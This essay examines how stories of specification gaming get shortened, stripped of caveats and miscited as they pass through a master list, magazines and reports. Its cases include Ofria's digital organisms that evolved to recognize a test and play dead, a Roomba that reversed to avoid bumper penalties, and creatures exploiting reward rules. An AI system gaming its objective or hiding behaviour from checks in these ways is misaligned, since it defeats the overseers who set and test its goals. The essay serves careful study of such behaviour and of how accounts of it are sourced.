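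The row replaces "some" with "the creatures", so a reader will assume that all or most of them did this. Lehman and colleagues do not give a number, and Krcah's 2008 paper is the place to look for one. The row also leaves out the first round, so readers don't learn that the score the creatures beat was itself an attempt to close a loophole. Krakovna needs cases like this when someone tells her to patch the problem and move on. Shortening does not always make a story more alarming, and here it removed some of the list's best evidence.

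### Which losses change the lesson

These rows and others like them leave out five kinds of detail. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to use the story for.

- The fix is usually the most serious loss, because people use these stories to argue about whether anyone can prevent such behaviour. Even the longest row leaves it out. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from getting faster at copying themselves, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and play dead. When he randomized the test's inputs, they evolved to do the tasks that sped them up only some of the time, so that some slipped through. The row stops there, with the organisms "continuing to accelerate their replication thereafter". In the 2018 collection, Ofria then compares each organism with its ancestors, removes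 any that would outpace them, and solves the problem.
- Frequency matters to anyone who wants to say how often optimizers cheat, and hardly at all to someone who only needs to show that they can. Robert Feldt evolved software to control a brake for aircraft, and his simulator "sometimes" calculated an enormous force as zero. The row drops "sometimes", but restoring it would not give anyone a rate. Published papers may not help either. Schulte and colleagues ran their method 100 times on each of seven programs and got a valid repair in 34% of runs on average, but they do not count the runs that cheated.
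- Rows often leave out who or what did the choosing, and the wording then suggests a motive. In one, a game-playing program "deliberately dies", and in another a robot hand "pretends to grasp an object". Some scoring process selected these behaviours, and neither row contains evidence of an intention. This matters a great deal if the reader is interested in deception, and very little if the reader is designing a better test.
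- Losing the setting is often harmless, but it can make a story seem to be about another kind of system. Feldt's software worked a cable that stops aircraft on the deck of a carrier. The row calls it an "algorithm for landing aircraft", which sounds like an autopilot. In another row, soft-bodied creatures exploit a "coarse physics simulation" by sinking into the floor and getting pushed back out. The simulator actually took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, and evolution had pared the creatures down to a few cells, so their own shape made the simulation coarse. The full story is stranger than the row.
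- The teller's doubts usually concern the cause, so losing them weakens the explanation more than the report of the behaviour. The "apparently" in the preprint's account of NERO is an example. One row does keep a doubt, warning that a supposed flaw in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* may be an intentional feature.

### Experiments on shortening

Psychologists studied this kind of loss long before anyone collected stories about AI. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett describes experiments in which one person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next person did the same with that version, and so on. One of the stories, a Native American folk tale, got shorter, lost its strangest details and came to resemble a conventional English story. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), had people describe a picture to someone who could not see it, who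 then described it to the next person. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings. People also changed the remaining details to fit their expectations. This may have happened in the mushrooms row, whose writer perhaps expected neural networks to look at pictures.

The people in these experiments worked from memory, but someone who writes a row for a spreadsheet can keep the source open, so forgetting is only part of the explanation. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, gave ten language models scientific texts to summarize and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. They looked for conclusions broader than the original ones, for instance because the model had dropped a "some" or turned a result in the past tense into a general claim in the present.

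Most of the models overgeneralized, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The rates for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 26% to 73%. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that models asked for accuracy were twice as likely to overgeneralize as models asked for a simple summary. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All the models tested are now out of date, so the rates should not be applied to current systems. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* adds that the study used only a few kinds of prompt and mostly medical research.

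Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries by human experts. The models' odds of overgeneralizing were 4.85 times the experts' odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.06 to 7.70. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). If the experts had overgeneralized in 20% of their summaries, for example, their odds would be 0.25. The models' odds would then be about 1.21, which corresponds to overgeneralizing in about 55% of summaries, or 2.7 times as often as the experts. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the event is rare, and overgeneralizing was not rare.

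Even research on overgeneralizing loses its caveats when people shorten it. Live Science describes the models as "five times more likely" to oversimplify, dropping the "nearly" from "nearly five times more likely" in the abstract by Peters and Chin-Yee. Healthcare in Europe's *Generative AI routinely blows up science findings* reports "inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases", which omits the lower end of the range and calls the conclusions inaccurate rather than too broad.

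The grammar of a summary can have the same effect. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) discusses generics, which are statements about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most", for example "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Such statements can lead readers to overgeneralize. The master list's row on Karl Sims's falling creatures begins "Creatures bred for speed grow really tall", which reads like a general rule but describes Sims's early attempts, before he changed the simulation. "In Sims's first attempts, creatures bred for speed grew really tall" is only four words longer and makes no claim about other creatures.

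### Keeping the caveats in a row

About a dozen rows avoid most of these problems because they contain at least a sentence copied from the original source. A second row on Q*bert describes a run in which the platforms started to blink and the player quickly gained close to a million points. The row quotes the Freiburg team, so it includes the words "For a reason unknown to us". A row on simulated games of hide-and-seek also keeps the original qualifier, "in rare cases". Retelling a story from a row is also safer than retelling it from memory. When Krakovna mentioned the Q*bert run in a discussion of the list, she gave the score as "millions" of points.

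When the source has no suitable sentence, a writer can still keep the main caveats. The mushrooms row has 29 words, and this version has 37:

> Some simulated foragers, meant to learn which items were poisonous, evolved to eat every second item, because food and poison alternated. Randomizing the order fixed this. This account is a recollection from 2018, and the 2015 paper describes only the corrected experiment.

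The new version leaves out the mushrooms and the images. It uses "some" because Lehman and colleagues don't give the number of networks that used the trick. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, who all co-wrote the 2018 collection, are the people to ask for that number. The last sentence is for readers who open the 2015 paper, find a random order and wonder whether somebody invented the story.

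## Citing private conversations and informal posts

The mushrooms row at least leads to a paper about the right project. Other stories never had a paper of their own, because they began as a researcher's remark to a colleague or comment under a news article. Whoever adds such a story to the master list still has to fill in the columns for authors and original source, so a comment on a web forum ("Ierymenko, 2013") and an article in *Nature* ("Wilke et al, 2001") look equally reliable in *Specification Gaming Examples*.

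When academic writers cite something they learned in private, they conventionally name the person, add the words "personal communication" and a date, and leave the item out of the reference list because readers cannot look it up. This is honest, but the label tends to get lost when later writers repeat the claim, because they need a source to list and the only one available is the paper that mentioned the conversation.

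### A soccer player that vibrated

One row is about a soccer robot whose trainers rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to get to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as fast as possible. The row lists the authors as "Ng et al, 1999" (Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell), cites their paper on reward shaping as the original source, and credits Gwern Branwen for the example. Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes the robot in almost the same words, but attributes the story to "David Andre & Astro Teller in Ng et al 1999". So the robot was Andre and Teller's, and Ng and his co-authors passed the story on.

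The story probably became a reference in five steps:

1. Andre and Teller see a player vibrate against the ball and tell a colleague. Andre was a computer scientist at Berkeley, where Ng, Harada and Russell also worked.
2. Ng, Harada and Russell mention the story in a paper and name the two witnesses.
3. Branwen copies the example into his own list, with both the witnesses and the paper.
4. Someone copies Branwen's sentence into the master list and enters only the paper's authors in the authors column.
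5. A writer who relies on the master list cites Ng and colleagues for the soccer robot, as if they had trained it.

Very little got lost along the way, but the two missing names are the ones a checker needs most.

The 1999 paper has little about soccer and is mostly mathematics about reward shaping, which means giving a learning program extra rewards for steps that seem to lead towards its goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, illustrates the danger with a short path. The learner loses 1 point for each step and gets 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the learner gains a point each time it goes forward and back. It can repeat this forever and collect more points than it would by reaching the goal.

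Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of extra reward is safe. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential (Φ), and pays the learner for the change in potential:

extra reward = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. An extra reward of this form does not change the best behaviour. In Klassen's example, a step forward now earns an extra 3 points and a step back loses an extra 3, so going back and forth loses 2 points overall, as it did originally. The same idea would stop a soccer player from vibrating. If touching the ball has a potential of 1 and not touching it has a potential of 0, then without discounting the player gains a point on making contact and loses it on breaking contact.

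The experiments Klassen presents all take place on grids, where the learner has to get from one corner to the opposite one. He also quotes an example from outside the paper, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for driving towards a goal. They wrote that it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres "around the starting point". In both Branwen's version and the master list, the bicycle circles the goal. Anyone can catch that mistake by checking Randløv and Alstrøm's published account. If the soccer story contains a similar mistake, only Andre or Teller can catch it.

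### What Andre and Teller published

In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) describe a team they entered in the simulator league of RoboCup-98, a robot soccer competition. The players were programs in a simulated match, not physical robots. Andre and Teller bred whole teams of eleven by genetic programming, which applies an evolutionary algorithm to program code. Early teams almost never scored a goal, so the fitness function included small rewards for getting near the ball and for kicking it.

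A reward like this could easily produce a vibrating player. Among teams that could not score goals, one that tapped the ball constantly would have ranked well. That advantage would have disappeared as soon as some teams learned to score goals, because each goal was worth a full point per player, while the kicking score varied by at most a hundredth of a point.

In the longer version of the paper, also titled *Evolving Team Darwin United*, a player had to kick the ball repeatedly and see it roll just out of kicking range to get the best kicking score. A player that vibrated against the ball would not have met this condition. Andre and Teller do not explain why they included it. They may have added it after seeing a player do this, or they may have foreseen the problem.

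Neither version mentions vibrating, so Ng, Harada and Russell almost certainly heard about it in conversation or by email. Andre and Teller did publish a more flattering surprise, in which their team used an offside trap to force a draw against a much better team. The trap had evolved while their team was training against the 1997 champions.

The story therefore has two named witnesses and is quite likely to be true. If it is about this team, "robot" and "reward-shaping" in the row are misleading, since the first suggests a machine and the second suggests reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards during its own lifetime. But Andre and Teller may have trained some other player. Either of them could say which system it was, and old code or fitness logs might show the behaviour. Until the system is identified, a writer should not "correct" the robot to a simulated player.

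### Organisms that played dead

The story of Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped copying themselves whenever his program tested them, should have been easier to cite because Ofria co-wrote the 2018 collection. Yet the master list credits "Wilke et al, 2001" and gives the original source as a *Nature* article on evolution at high mutation rates. Ofria co-wrote that article with four others.

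The mistake probably comes from the way Lehman and colleagues introduce the story. They place the reference after a phrase about research on how organisms cope with high mutation rates, before they mention any test. It is a background citation, which identifies only the project a story belongs to, but whoever filled in the row probably mistook it for a source on the event, as happened with NERO.

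The experiment in the *Nature* article seems to have been a different one. According to a Caltech press release, the researchers made twelve pairs of digital organisms compete at a range of mutation rates. At higher rates, the advantage in every pair shifted to the organism that copied itself more slowly, apparently because mutations did it less harm. Ofria tested new mutants and deleted the improved ones, which such a contest does not require.

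The dates don't fit well either. In *Discover* in 2005, four years after the *Nature* article, Carl Zimmer wrote that Ofria had tried the test "not long ago". The phrase is vague, and people often misjudge how long ago something happened, but the timing makes the 2001 article an even less likely source.

Zimmer's article is a much better source. Written 13 years before the collection appeared, it tells the story as an example of organisms outwitting Ofria. Zimmer explains that Ofria ran every mutant through a special test and killed it if the mutation was beneficial. The two accounts differ only slightly, in Ofria's motive: in Discover, he wants to see what happens if he stops the organisms from adapting, while in the 2018 collection he wants to separate the benefit of performing tasks from the ability to withstand mutations. Both could be true, since a researcher may well give a journalist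 the simpler reason.

A checker could also look for confirmation in Avida, the program Ofria used. It was already freely available in 2005, and old versions of its code may still contain the test and the later repairs. Ofria's settings from the time would be even better evidence, since the trick worked only because he had left the test inputs unchanged.

The master list has more than once given a background citation as the original source. Twelve of its rows credit the 2018 collection but name another work as the original source. In the rows about NERO and the mushrooms, that work does not describe the surprise, and the same is probably true of the rows about the disabled gripper and the organisms that played dead. All four references are to real papers on the right research programme, often by the right people, so a quick check of the title would not reveal the problem.

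### Robots that drove behind the food

The 2018 collection relies on a personal communication for one of its stories. Sara Mitri and her colleagues evolved small two-wheeled robots, some real and some simulated, that had to find food and avoid poison. Large red lights represented both food and poison, and the robots could tell them apart only from close up. Each robot could switch on a blue light. Under conditions that favoured cooperation, the robots evolved to switch on their blue lights near the food, which helped others find it.

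When the conditions favoured competition, the researchers expected the robots to keep their blue lights off. Some robots lit up after finding the food but drove behind it, which hid the signal from their competitors. Lehman and colleagues put the words "personal communication" after this last detail. The label is useful because it shows readers which part of the story they probably won't find in the cited papers. Most of the collection's stories don't distinguish such details from published ones.

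The label would be more useful with a name and a date. Writers normally use it for what someone who isn't an author told them, but Mitri is one of the paper's authors. She is the most likely source, though it could have been a colleague of hers.

A checker also needs to separate the observation from its interpretation. A robot might end up behind the food for a more ordinary reason, such as the way it turned after arriving. Records of the robots' positions could help settle this. If the robots were hiding their signal, they should have parked behind the food more often when competing than when cooperating, and their competitors should have found the food less often as a result. A checker can start with Mitri's papers and any surviving videos. A checker who finds nothing there should ask her rather than conclude that the behaviour never occurred.

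### A comment about disk timing

Some stories have no academic paper behind them. At least seven rows of the master list name an informal post or video as the original source: three YouTube videos, a game developer's blog, a bug report on GitHub, a tweet and a forum comment.

Adam Ierymenko wrote the forum comment in 2013 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in a thread about an article on Microsoft's system for ranking employees. According to the row, a genetic algorithm (a type of evolutionary algorithm) was supposed to classify images but learned to infer the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive. Ierymenko presumably offered this as an analogy for people who game a ranking. Branwen summarizes the story in one line with a link. Neither summary indicates whether Ierymenko ran the experiment, watched it or heard about it from someone else, so this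 is the first thing to look for in the comment.

The basic mechanism is plausible. A traditional hard disk has to turn until the right spot passes under the reading head. At 7,200 revolutions a minute, one turn takes about 8.3 milliseconds, long enough for a processor to carry out millions of instructions. If someone had stored all the images of one kind together, those images might have taken measurably longer to load than the others.

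The evolved program would also need some way to detect the delay, such as reading a clock or opening the files itself, because a classifier that receives only the pixels of an image cannot do so. The delay would also have to recur. Operating systems usually keep recently used files in memory, and once a file is in memory, its place on the disk makes no difference. An evolutionary algorithm tests its candidates on the same images repeatedly, so the trick would work best with a collection of images too large to fit in memory.

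These are questions for Ierymenko, and they do not show that the story is false. The code or a description of what the evolved programs could do would answer most of them. If neither survives, someone could try to reproduce the effect with an old disk. Success would at least show that the effect is possible.

### A Roomba that drove backwards

The tweet came from an account called Custard Smingleigh, presumably a pseudonym. The account's owner had connected a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum and wanted it to get around without bumping into things. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back.

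The number in the tweet's web address encodes the time of posting, which was 8 November 2018. The master list credits a Tumblr blog for the Roomba example. The address of the Tumblr post contains the names of other accounts, which suggests that several people had already shared it. Later, someone on a discussion forum asked for the strongest real-world examples, from deployed systems rather than demonstrations, of AI behaviour that might scale up to serious risks. One person replied with the Roomba example from the master list, but expressed some doubt about whether it counted.

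That doubt was reasonable. If the story is true, the Roomba drove around a real home, but it was one person's project, not a deployed product. The master list and the forum reply made the story more prominent but added no evidence to the tweet.

Even the wording is uncertain. The master list and Branwen both present the text as the tweeter's own words, but Branwen has "Roomba 650" and "learned" where the master list has "Roomba" and "learnt", so at least one of them is not an exact copy. The differences are harmless, but they show why a quotation should come from the original post.

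The story makes sense, since a robot that scores points for speed and loses them only when its front bumper touches something can score well by reversing. But the tweet omits how the program measured speed. If it counted wheel turns, a Roomba stuck against a wall with its wheels spinning would also have scored well. A writer can ask the account's owner for a short video, to see what the robot did, and for the reward code, to see why. A tidy story with a punchline does well on Twitter whether or not it is true, so a writer who can get neither should describe it as one person's unconfirmed account.

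### When an informal report is the better one

An informal report can contain more checkable detail than a published one. Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes an example from Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher whose team wanted a program to recognize 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The program did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that influence a classifier, showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects.

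Dietterich says this was his own project. He explains what his team did, how they found the cause, and that they should have photographed the specimens in random order. He also admits to being embarrassed, and people seldom invent stories that make them look careless in their own field. His account lacks a date and a reference, but it is far more informative than the sentence about the soccer robot, even though that sentence cites a conference paper.

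In a 2018 blog post, Alex Irpan also made clear that three of his stories were second-hand. He had heard them from other researchers and found them plausible, but had not seen videos of them. Anyone who repeats the stories can easily include this caveat. In one, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point above a table. The point's position depended on the table, which nobody had fixed in place, so the arm slammed the table until the target landed next to the arm.

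The caveat matters because the master list has a similar story from another source, in which a robot arm was supposed to slide a block to a target on a table but moved the table instead. That story comes from a GitHub bug report from the same year, about a named piece of software that other people can run. Someone who confuses the two stories might wrongly attribute the bug report to Irpan's friend.

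### What medicine has learned about bad citations

Medical researchers have studied how citations make a claim look better supported than it is. In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the belief that a protein called beta amyloid damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He mapped 242 papers and 675 citations. Authors overwhelmingly cited the studies that supported the belief and neglected those with contrary results. Many papers repeated the claim without adding data. Some authors cited papers that did not address the claim, which Greenberg called dead-end citations, and others cited a hypothesis as fact.

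The *Nature* article in the row about Ofria's organisms is very probably a dead end of this kind. Greenberg's work also explains why a story with one source can seem to have many. For the vibrating soccer player, Branwen's list, the master list and everything that cites them depend on whatever Andre and Teller told their colleagues. Greenberg's findings about neglected evidence are harder to apply here. Several laboratories had studied the muscle disease and some had got contrary results, but nobody seems to have published evidence against the soccer story.

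Greenberg chose one troubled belief, so his study cannot show how common bad citations are. In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine* (2025), Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas combined 46 studies that checked statements in medical papers against the sources cited for them, about 32,000 comparisons in all. In about 17% of cases, the cited source did not properly support the statement. About half of these errors, or 8% of all the comparisons, were serious. Accuracy had not clearly improved over the years.

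The 17% figure from the medical studies is a poor basis for predicting ten or eleven bad rows among the master list's 62. Those studies covered journal articles, which have editors and reviewers, and their results varied widely. The master list is a volunteer project in which many rows depend on someone else's summary. Four doubtful rows out of twelve is a third, but with so few rows the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 61%, and the twelve are not a random sample of the list.

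The medical figures also don't measure how many statements were false. Baethge and Jergas counted a citation as wrong if the source did not support the statement, and such a statement can still be true. Ofria's organisms very probably did play dead, whether or not the *Nature* article says so. But a wrong citation does more damage to the soccer player story, because there may be no other source for it, while a reader who finds a bad citation in medicine can often look for another study of the same question.

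### Naming the witness and the document

Most of these problems come from using one author-and-year label to show both who saw the event and where a reader can find the account. A careful writer names the witness and cites the source separately.

| Story | Citation in circulation | More accurate citation |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrating soccer player | Ng et al, 1999 | David Andre and Astro Teller, as reported by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) |
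| Organisms that played dead | Wilke et al, 2001 | Charles Ofria's recollection in the 2018 collection; Carl Zimmer described the test in a 2005 magazine article |
| Robots that drove behind the food | Personal communication | Personal communication in the 2018 collection, probably from Sara Mitri; no name or date given |
| Disk timing | Ierymenko, 2013 | Adam Ierymenko, comment on Hacker News, 2013, with a note on whether he ran the experiment himself |
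| Backwards Roomba | Custard Smingleigh's tweet | Custard Smingleigh, tweet of 8 November 2018; the owner's own account, unconfirmed |

These citations are longer than a surname and a year, but each would fit in the master list's existing columns. For a post, the writer should also copy the exact words and save the page in a public web archive, since the author can delete the post. For a conversation, the writer can ask the speaker to confirm the story in an email and to agree to the email's publication, so that other people can read it.

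## Retelling the stories to the public

Most people read these stories in a magazine, a popular book or an advocacy group's report, and never see the master list or the papers behind it. The writer has often started from someone else's summary. The "Superweapons" row of the master list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, is about Elite Dangerous, an online space game by the British company Frontier Developments. According to the row, the game's AI "started crafting overly powerful weapons", but the row also quotes Frontier, which blamed "some form of networking issue". Wired's *Algorithms Acting Out* leaves out the networking issue and describes algorithms that "exploited flaws in the rules" of the game "to invent powerful new weapons".

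### What went wrong in Elite Dangerous

In late May 2016 Frontier released an update called Engineers, which introduced modified weapons. Some of the game's computer-controlled ships (non-player characters, or NPCs) got them too. Players soon complained about NPCs with impossibly powerful guns, and Frontier took the modified weapons away from the NPCs while it looked for the cause.

Mark Allen, the programmer who found the bug, explained it in *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*, a thread on Frontier's forum. For each weapon, the game stores 40 to 50 values, such as range and rate of fire, and a pointer that records where in memory to find them. Allen had rewritten this part of the program so that a pointer could also lead to the values of a modified weapon.

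The trouble started when the game handed control of an NPC from one player's computer to another's. A particular sequence of events, combined with Allen's misunderstanding of a networking function, could leave the pointer pointing to a different weapon's values. The game's automatic checks missed this because the values were valid. A railgun could then behave like a slugshot and fire twelve shots at once. In Allen's tests, a huge plasma accelerator fired on every frame because it was using a beam laser's values. Sometimes the extra shots were only visual, but more rarely they did damage.

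In Allen's account, a ship got a hybrid weapon because of a faulty handover, with no learning, search or score involved. Destroying more players did not make a ship any more likely to get one. The NERO robots also depended on a bug, but a fitness function favoured the robots that benefited from it. Specification gaming requires an objective that the behaviour satisfies, and the hybrid weapons did not come from pursuing one. The row therefore describes an ordinary programming error, and it is on the list because gamers call computer-controlled opponents "the AI". Frontier may have used an optimizer elsewhere in the game, but Allen's explanation does not depend on one.

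If his explanation is right, someone playing alone should never meet a hybrid weapon, because there is no second computer to take over the ship. One player in the thread had tested the update mostly alone or in a private group and had not seen the bug. He had also mostly avoided combat, so his report is only weak support.

### How the ships became inventors

The wording began to change at Frontier itself. In the company's *NPC AI update*, community manager Zac Antonaci wrote that the networking issue had "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities". Players would know that "NPC AI" meant the computer-controlled ships, but to anyone else it sounds as if an intelligent system had worked out how to combine weapons. He also joked that the team did not think the AI "became sentient in a Skynet-style uprising", a reference to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

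The joke appears in the headline of Kotaku UK's *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016). The article quotes Antonaci's explanation, but only after stating as fact that the AI "was crafting super weapons that the designers had never intended". Crafting was a real feature of the update, so a reader would naturally assume that the ships had used it to design these weapons. The "hunting" in the headline came from deliberate changes unrelated to the bug. Frontier had made the ships better fighters and let them pull travelling players into battle, and it kept those changes.

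Kotaku UK could have used Allen's explanation in its article, which dates from 3 June, judging by the web address in the master list. On the evening of 1 June, a player had already copied Allen's whole post, with a link, into *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* (2016), a thread on another forum. The player's version was more accurate than Kotaku UK's because the player didn't try to summarize the post.

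Other outlets went further than Kotaku UK. PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* describes the AI as "building entirely new WMDs", although it also reprints Frontier's list of fixes, which describes the NPCs as "ending up with" hybrid weapons. In Futurism's *Is Skynet Real?*, the AI "found an opportunity to create super-weapons for itself", which gives the ships a motive. MCV's *Developers didn’t expect NPCs to create super weapons* credits Kotaku for the story but attributes to Frontier the Kotaku UK reporter's own remark that the designers had never intended such weapons.

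By October 2016 the story had reached the research literature. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) includes the entry "Game NPCs designed unauthorized superweapons" in a timeline meant only for "failures of intended intelligence". According to the paper, the timeline "has an exponential trend", so a bug involving a misdirected pointer is one of the data points for its claim about how fast AI failures are increasing.

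The story also has an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. *Game AI System Produces Imbalanced Game* says that the AI "went rogue". One classification on the page treats the event as a failure of specification, while another, assigned by a machine, lists it as a lack of capability or robustness. The entry links to eleven reports, of which eight are news stories from gaming and technology sites and three are round-ups of AI failures or risks. Two of the news stories, from Kotaku UK and PC Gamer, quote the same sentence from Antonaci, so they count as a single source for the cause.

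The master list took the story from Stuart Armstrong's earlier list and cites Kotaku UK. Wired probably took it from the master list, since at least five of Wired's items match rows there. If so, whoever wrote the Wired item saw the networking explanation and cut it. Wired also placed the fault in the game's rules, whereas Allen describes only a fault in the program, which applied one weapon's values to another.

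### Creatures that ate their children

The row called "Indolent Cannibals" describes a simulation that did involve selection. Larry Yaeger, then at Apple, built PolyWorld, a flat simulated world whose creatures eat, mate, fight and die. A small neural network controls each creature, every action uses energy, and a dead creature turns into food. Once a population could sustain itself by breeding, Yaeger applied no fitness function except survival.

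Yaeger (1994), *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, describes a type of creature that appeared in several of his simulations and lived in colonies that hardly moved. Colony members stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with each other, killed each other and ate the dead. These colonies were most common before Yaeger required parents to give some of their own energy to their young. Until then, every newborn arrived with free energy, and a creature that ate it gained energy that no parent had supplied. After the change, a newborn's energy came from its parents' reserves, so eating it mostly recovered energy they had already given up. The colonies then appeared only occasionally and briefly, near the corners of the simulated world.

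Yaeger also tested whether cannibalism explained why the colonies evolved. When he removed the food that dead creatures left behind, the colonies still evolved. He concluded that their main advantage was that mates were always close by. In *Polyworld* (1993), a text for the Ars Electronica festival, he had already called the word "cannibal" "somewhat of a misnomer". The experiment doesn't measure how much the free energy from dead creatures helped when it was available, and he gives no figures for this.

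Yaeger's later account, in a caption on his page *Polyworld Movies*, is less clear-cut. He writes that the creatures were "more like lazy, umm, maters", but also that children had been "an excellent energy source". A fair summary would include both the mates and the free food, and mention that Yaeger thought the mates mattered more.

The row in the master list describes the flaw in the energy rules correctly and cites the right paper. But it has the creatures mating "in order to produce new children which could be eaten", and mentions children as mates only in brackets, as a way to get more edible children. This nearly reverses Yaeger's conclusion, although his caption gives the row's version some support. Wired's item, headed "Infanticide", describes a species that "evolved to subsist on a diet of its own children". It omits the children's role as mates, the flaw, the repair and the ordinary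 food that grew all over PolyWorld.

A researcher also told the story this way. Janelle Weaver, reporting for the National Association of Science Writers in the United States, covered a talk by Virgil Griffith, a Caltech graduate student who used PolyWorld to study consciousness. "They were constantly eating their own children," Griffith said, calling this an immensely successful way of exploiting a bug. He was probably describing Yaeger's early simulations, because Weaver mentions a programming mistake that made reproduction effortless. She also credits Griffith with creating the program. A fact-checker who called Griffith about Wired's item might well have heard that it was correct, but his work with PolyWorld did not necessarily mean he had seen those early simulations himself.

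### Which retellings lead back to a source

Wired named no researcher or programmer in its items on PolyWorld, Elite Dangerous and an evolved circuit that worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. A magazine item of twenty words is too short to describe Yaeger's PolyWorld experiment, but it could include his name. Without a name or a date, even a well-informed reader can mistake an old story for a new one. Someone who shared the Wired feature on the website of the publisher PeerJ described the circuit item as "Thompson 1996 redux", as if somebody had repeated Adrian Thompson's experiment, but the circuit was very probably Thompson's own. The master list's row about the circuit does not mention the temperature, so Wired seems to have consulted at least one other source for this item.

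Kotaku covered the master list after the game developer Jim Crawford and others shared it on Twitter. The list cites Kotaku's British sister site, Kotaku UK, for the superweapons story. Kotaku named Krakovna and quoted her blog post, including her admission that specification gaming is "a somewhat vague category". That gives readers enough to find the list, and through it the sources of most of the examples.

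The collections also draw on popular writing. Janelle Shane writes about AI's mistakes for general readers on her blog, *AI Weirdness*, and in her book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*. Four rows of the master list, all about simulated creatures, credit both her and the 2018 collection. Each row also cites a research paper as the original source, so a reader can go straight to the research.

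The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, published *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), which sources its old and new examples differently. The report opens with three early examples: the boat race, the robot hand, and a simulated body that scooted along the ground instead of learning to walk. One of its 41 footnotes covers all three and cites DeepMind's 2020 article rather than the original experiments. Rogero makes this clear by crediting DeepMind's researchers only with chronicling the examples.

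A reader can trace the boat and the hand from the article to the master list, which names the original posts from OpenAI. The scooting body probably matches a row in that list whose source is a 2019 YouTube video by Code Bullet, who makes videos about programming. If so, a hobbyist's video has become an example in a policy report, under the name of a major laboratory. The video may be good evidence, but readers should know that the example comes from it.

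Rogero's sourcing is much better for events from 2025 and 2026. His footnotes cite reports by the companies and evaluators who observed the behaviour, so a reader can usually reach a first-hand account in one step. A writer with so much recent material has little reason to spend time on three old illustrations. But readers who meet the old examples only in reports like this one will not learn who ran the experiments.

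A retelling can be inaccurate even when it includes a direct reference. The 2016 timeline of AI failures gives a numbered reference for the simulated bicycle but describes the bicycle as circling the target, the same mistake as in the master list. The mistake was therefore in circulation before Krakovna started collecting.

### How quickly a caveat can disappear

A small calculation shows why the number of retellings matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who retells a story keeps a given caveat with probability 0.8 and works only from the previous version. The chance that the caveat survives four retellings is

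0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Everyone in this chain is fairly careful, and the caveat is still more likely than not to disappear.

The main thing this model leaves out is that some people go back to the source, where the caveat is still intact. Suppose that each reteller has a one-in-four chance of doing so, and again keeps the caveat with probability 0.8 if it is in the version they use. The probability p that the caveat is present after n retellings is then

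pₙ = 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.75 × pₙ₋₁)

with p₀ = 1 for the original. After four retellings the probability is about 0.56. However long the chain gets, it never falls below 0.5, whereas in the simpler model it falls towards zero. These numbers are invented too, but they show that even a minority of writers who check the original can keep a caveat in circulation.

Real retellings also differ in ways that neither formula covers. The networking explanation lasted as long as it did because one writer after another copied the same sentence from Antonaci. A writer with only twenty words will drop several caveats at once. Both formulas also count only what people leave out, but a writer had added the ships' motive in Futurism's version.

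## Tracing a story to its source

Finding a story's original source can take minutes or years. Reading one passage in a 1998 conference paper is enough to correct the story of the bicycle that circled its goal. Gwern Branwen and several other people spent more than five years looking for the source of a story about a neural network and some tanks, and never found one. The same eight steps apply to both searches, and each step can fail in a different way.

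1. Fix the exact claim. Write one sentence that states which system did what, and why. The sentence is too loose if a source could confirm it without describing the event. "Two researchers trained a bicycle agent" has this fault.
2. Collect dated versions. Date each by when someone published it, not by when the teller remembers hearing it. Ten versions with the same wording count as one, so a search that turns up only copies has found very little.
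3. Follow each citation until it ends. A chain has failed if it ends with someone who was not there and names nobody who was. It has also failed if it ends at a paper on the right project that leaves out the event, as the NERO and mushroom citations do.
4. Read the earliest text. The usual failure is to stop at a title or an abstract that looks right.
5. Compare the versions detail by detail, and mark where each detail first changes. If no detail stays the same throughout, there is nothing definite left to check.
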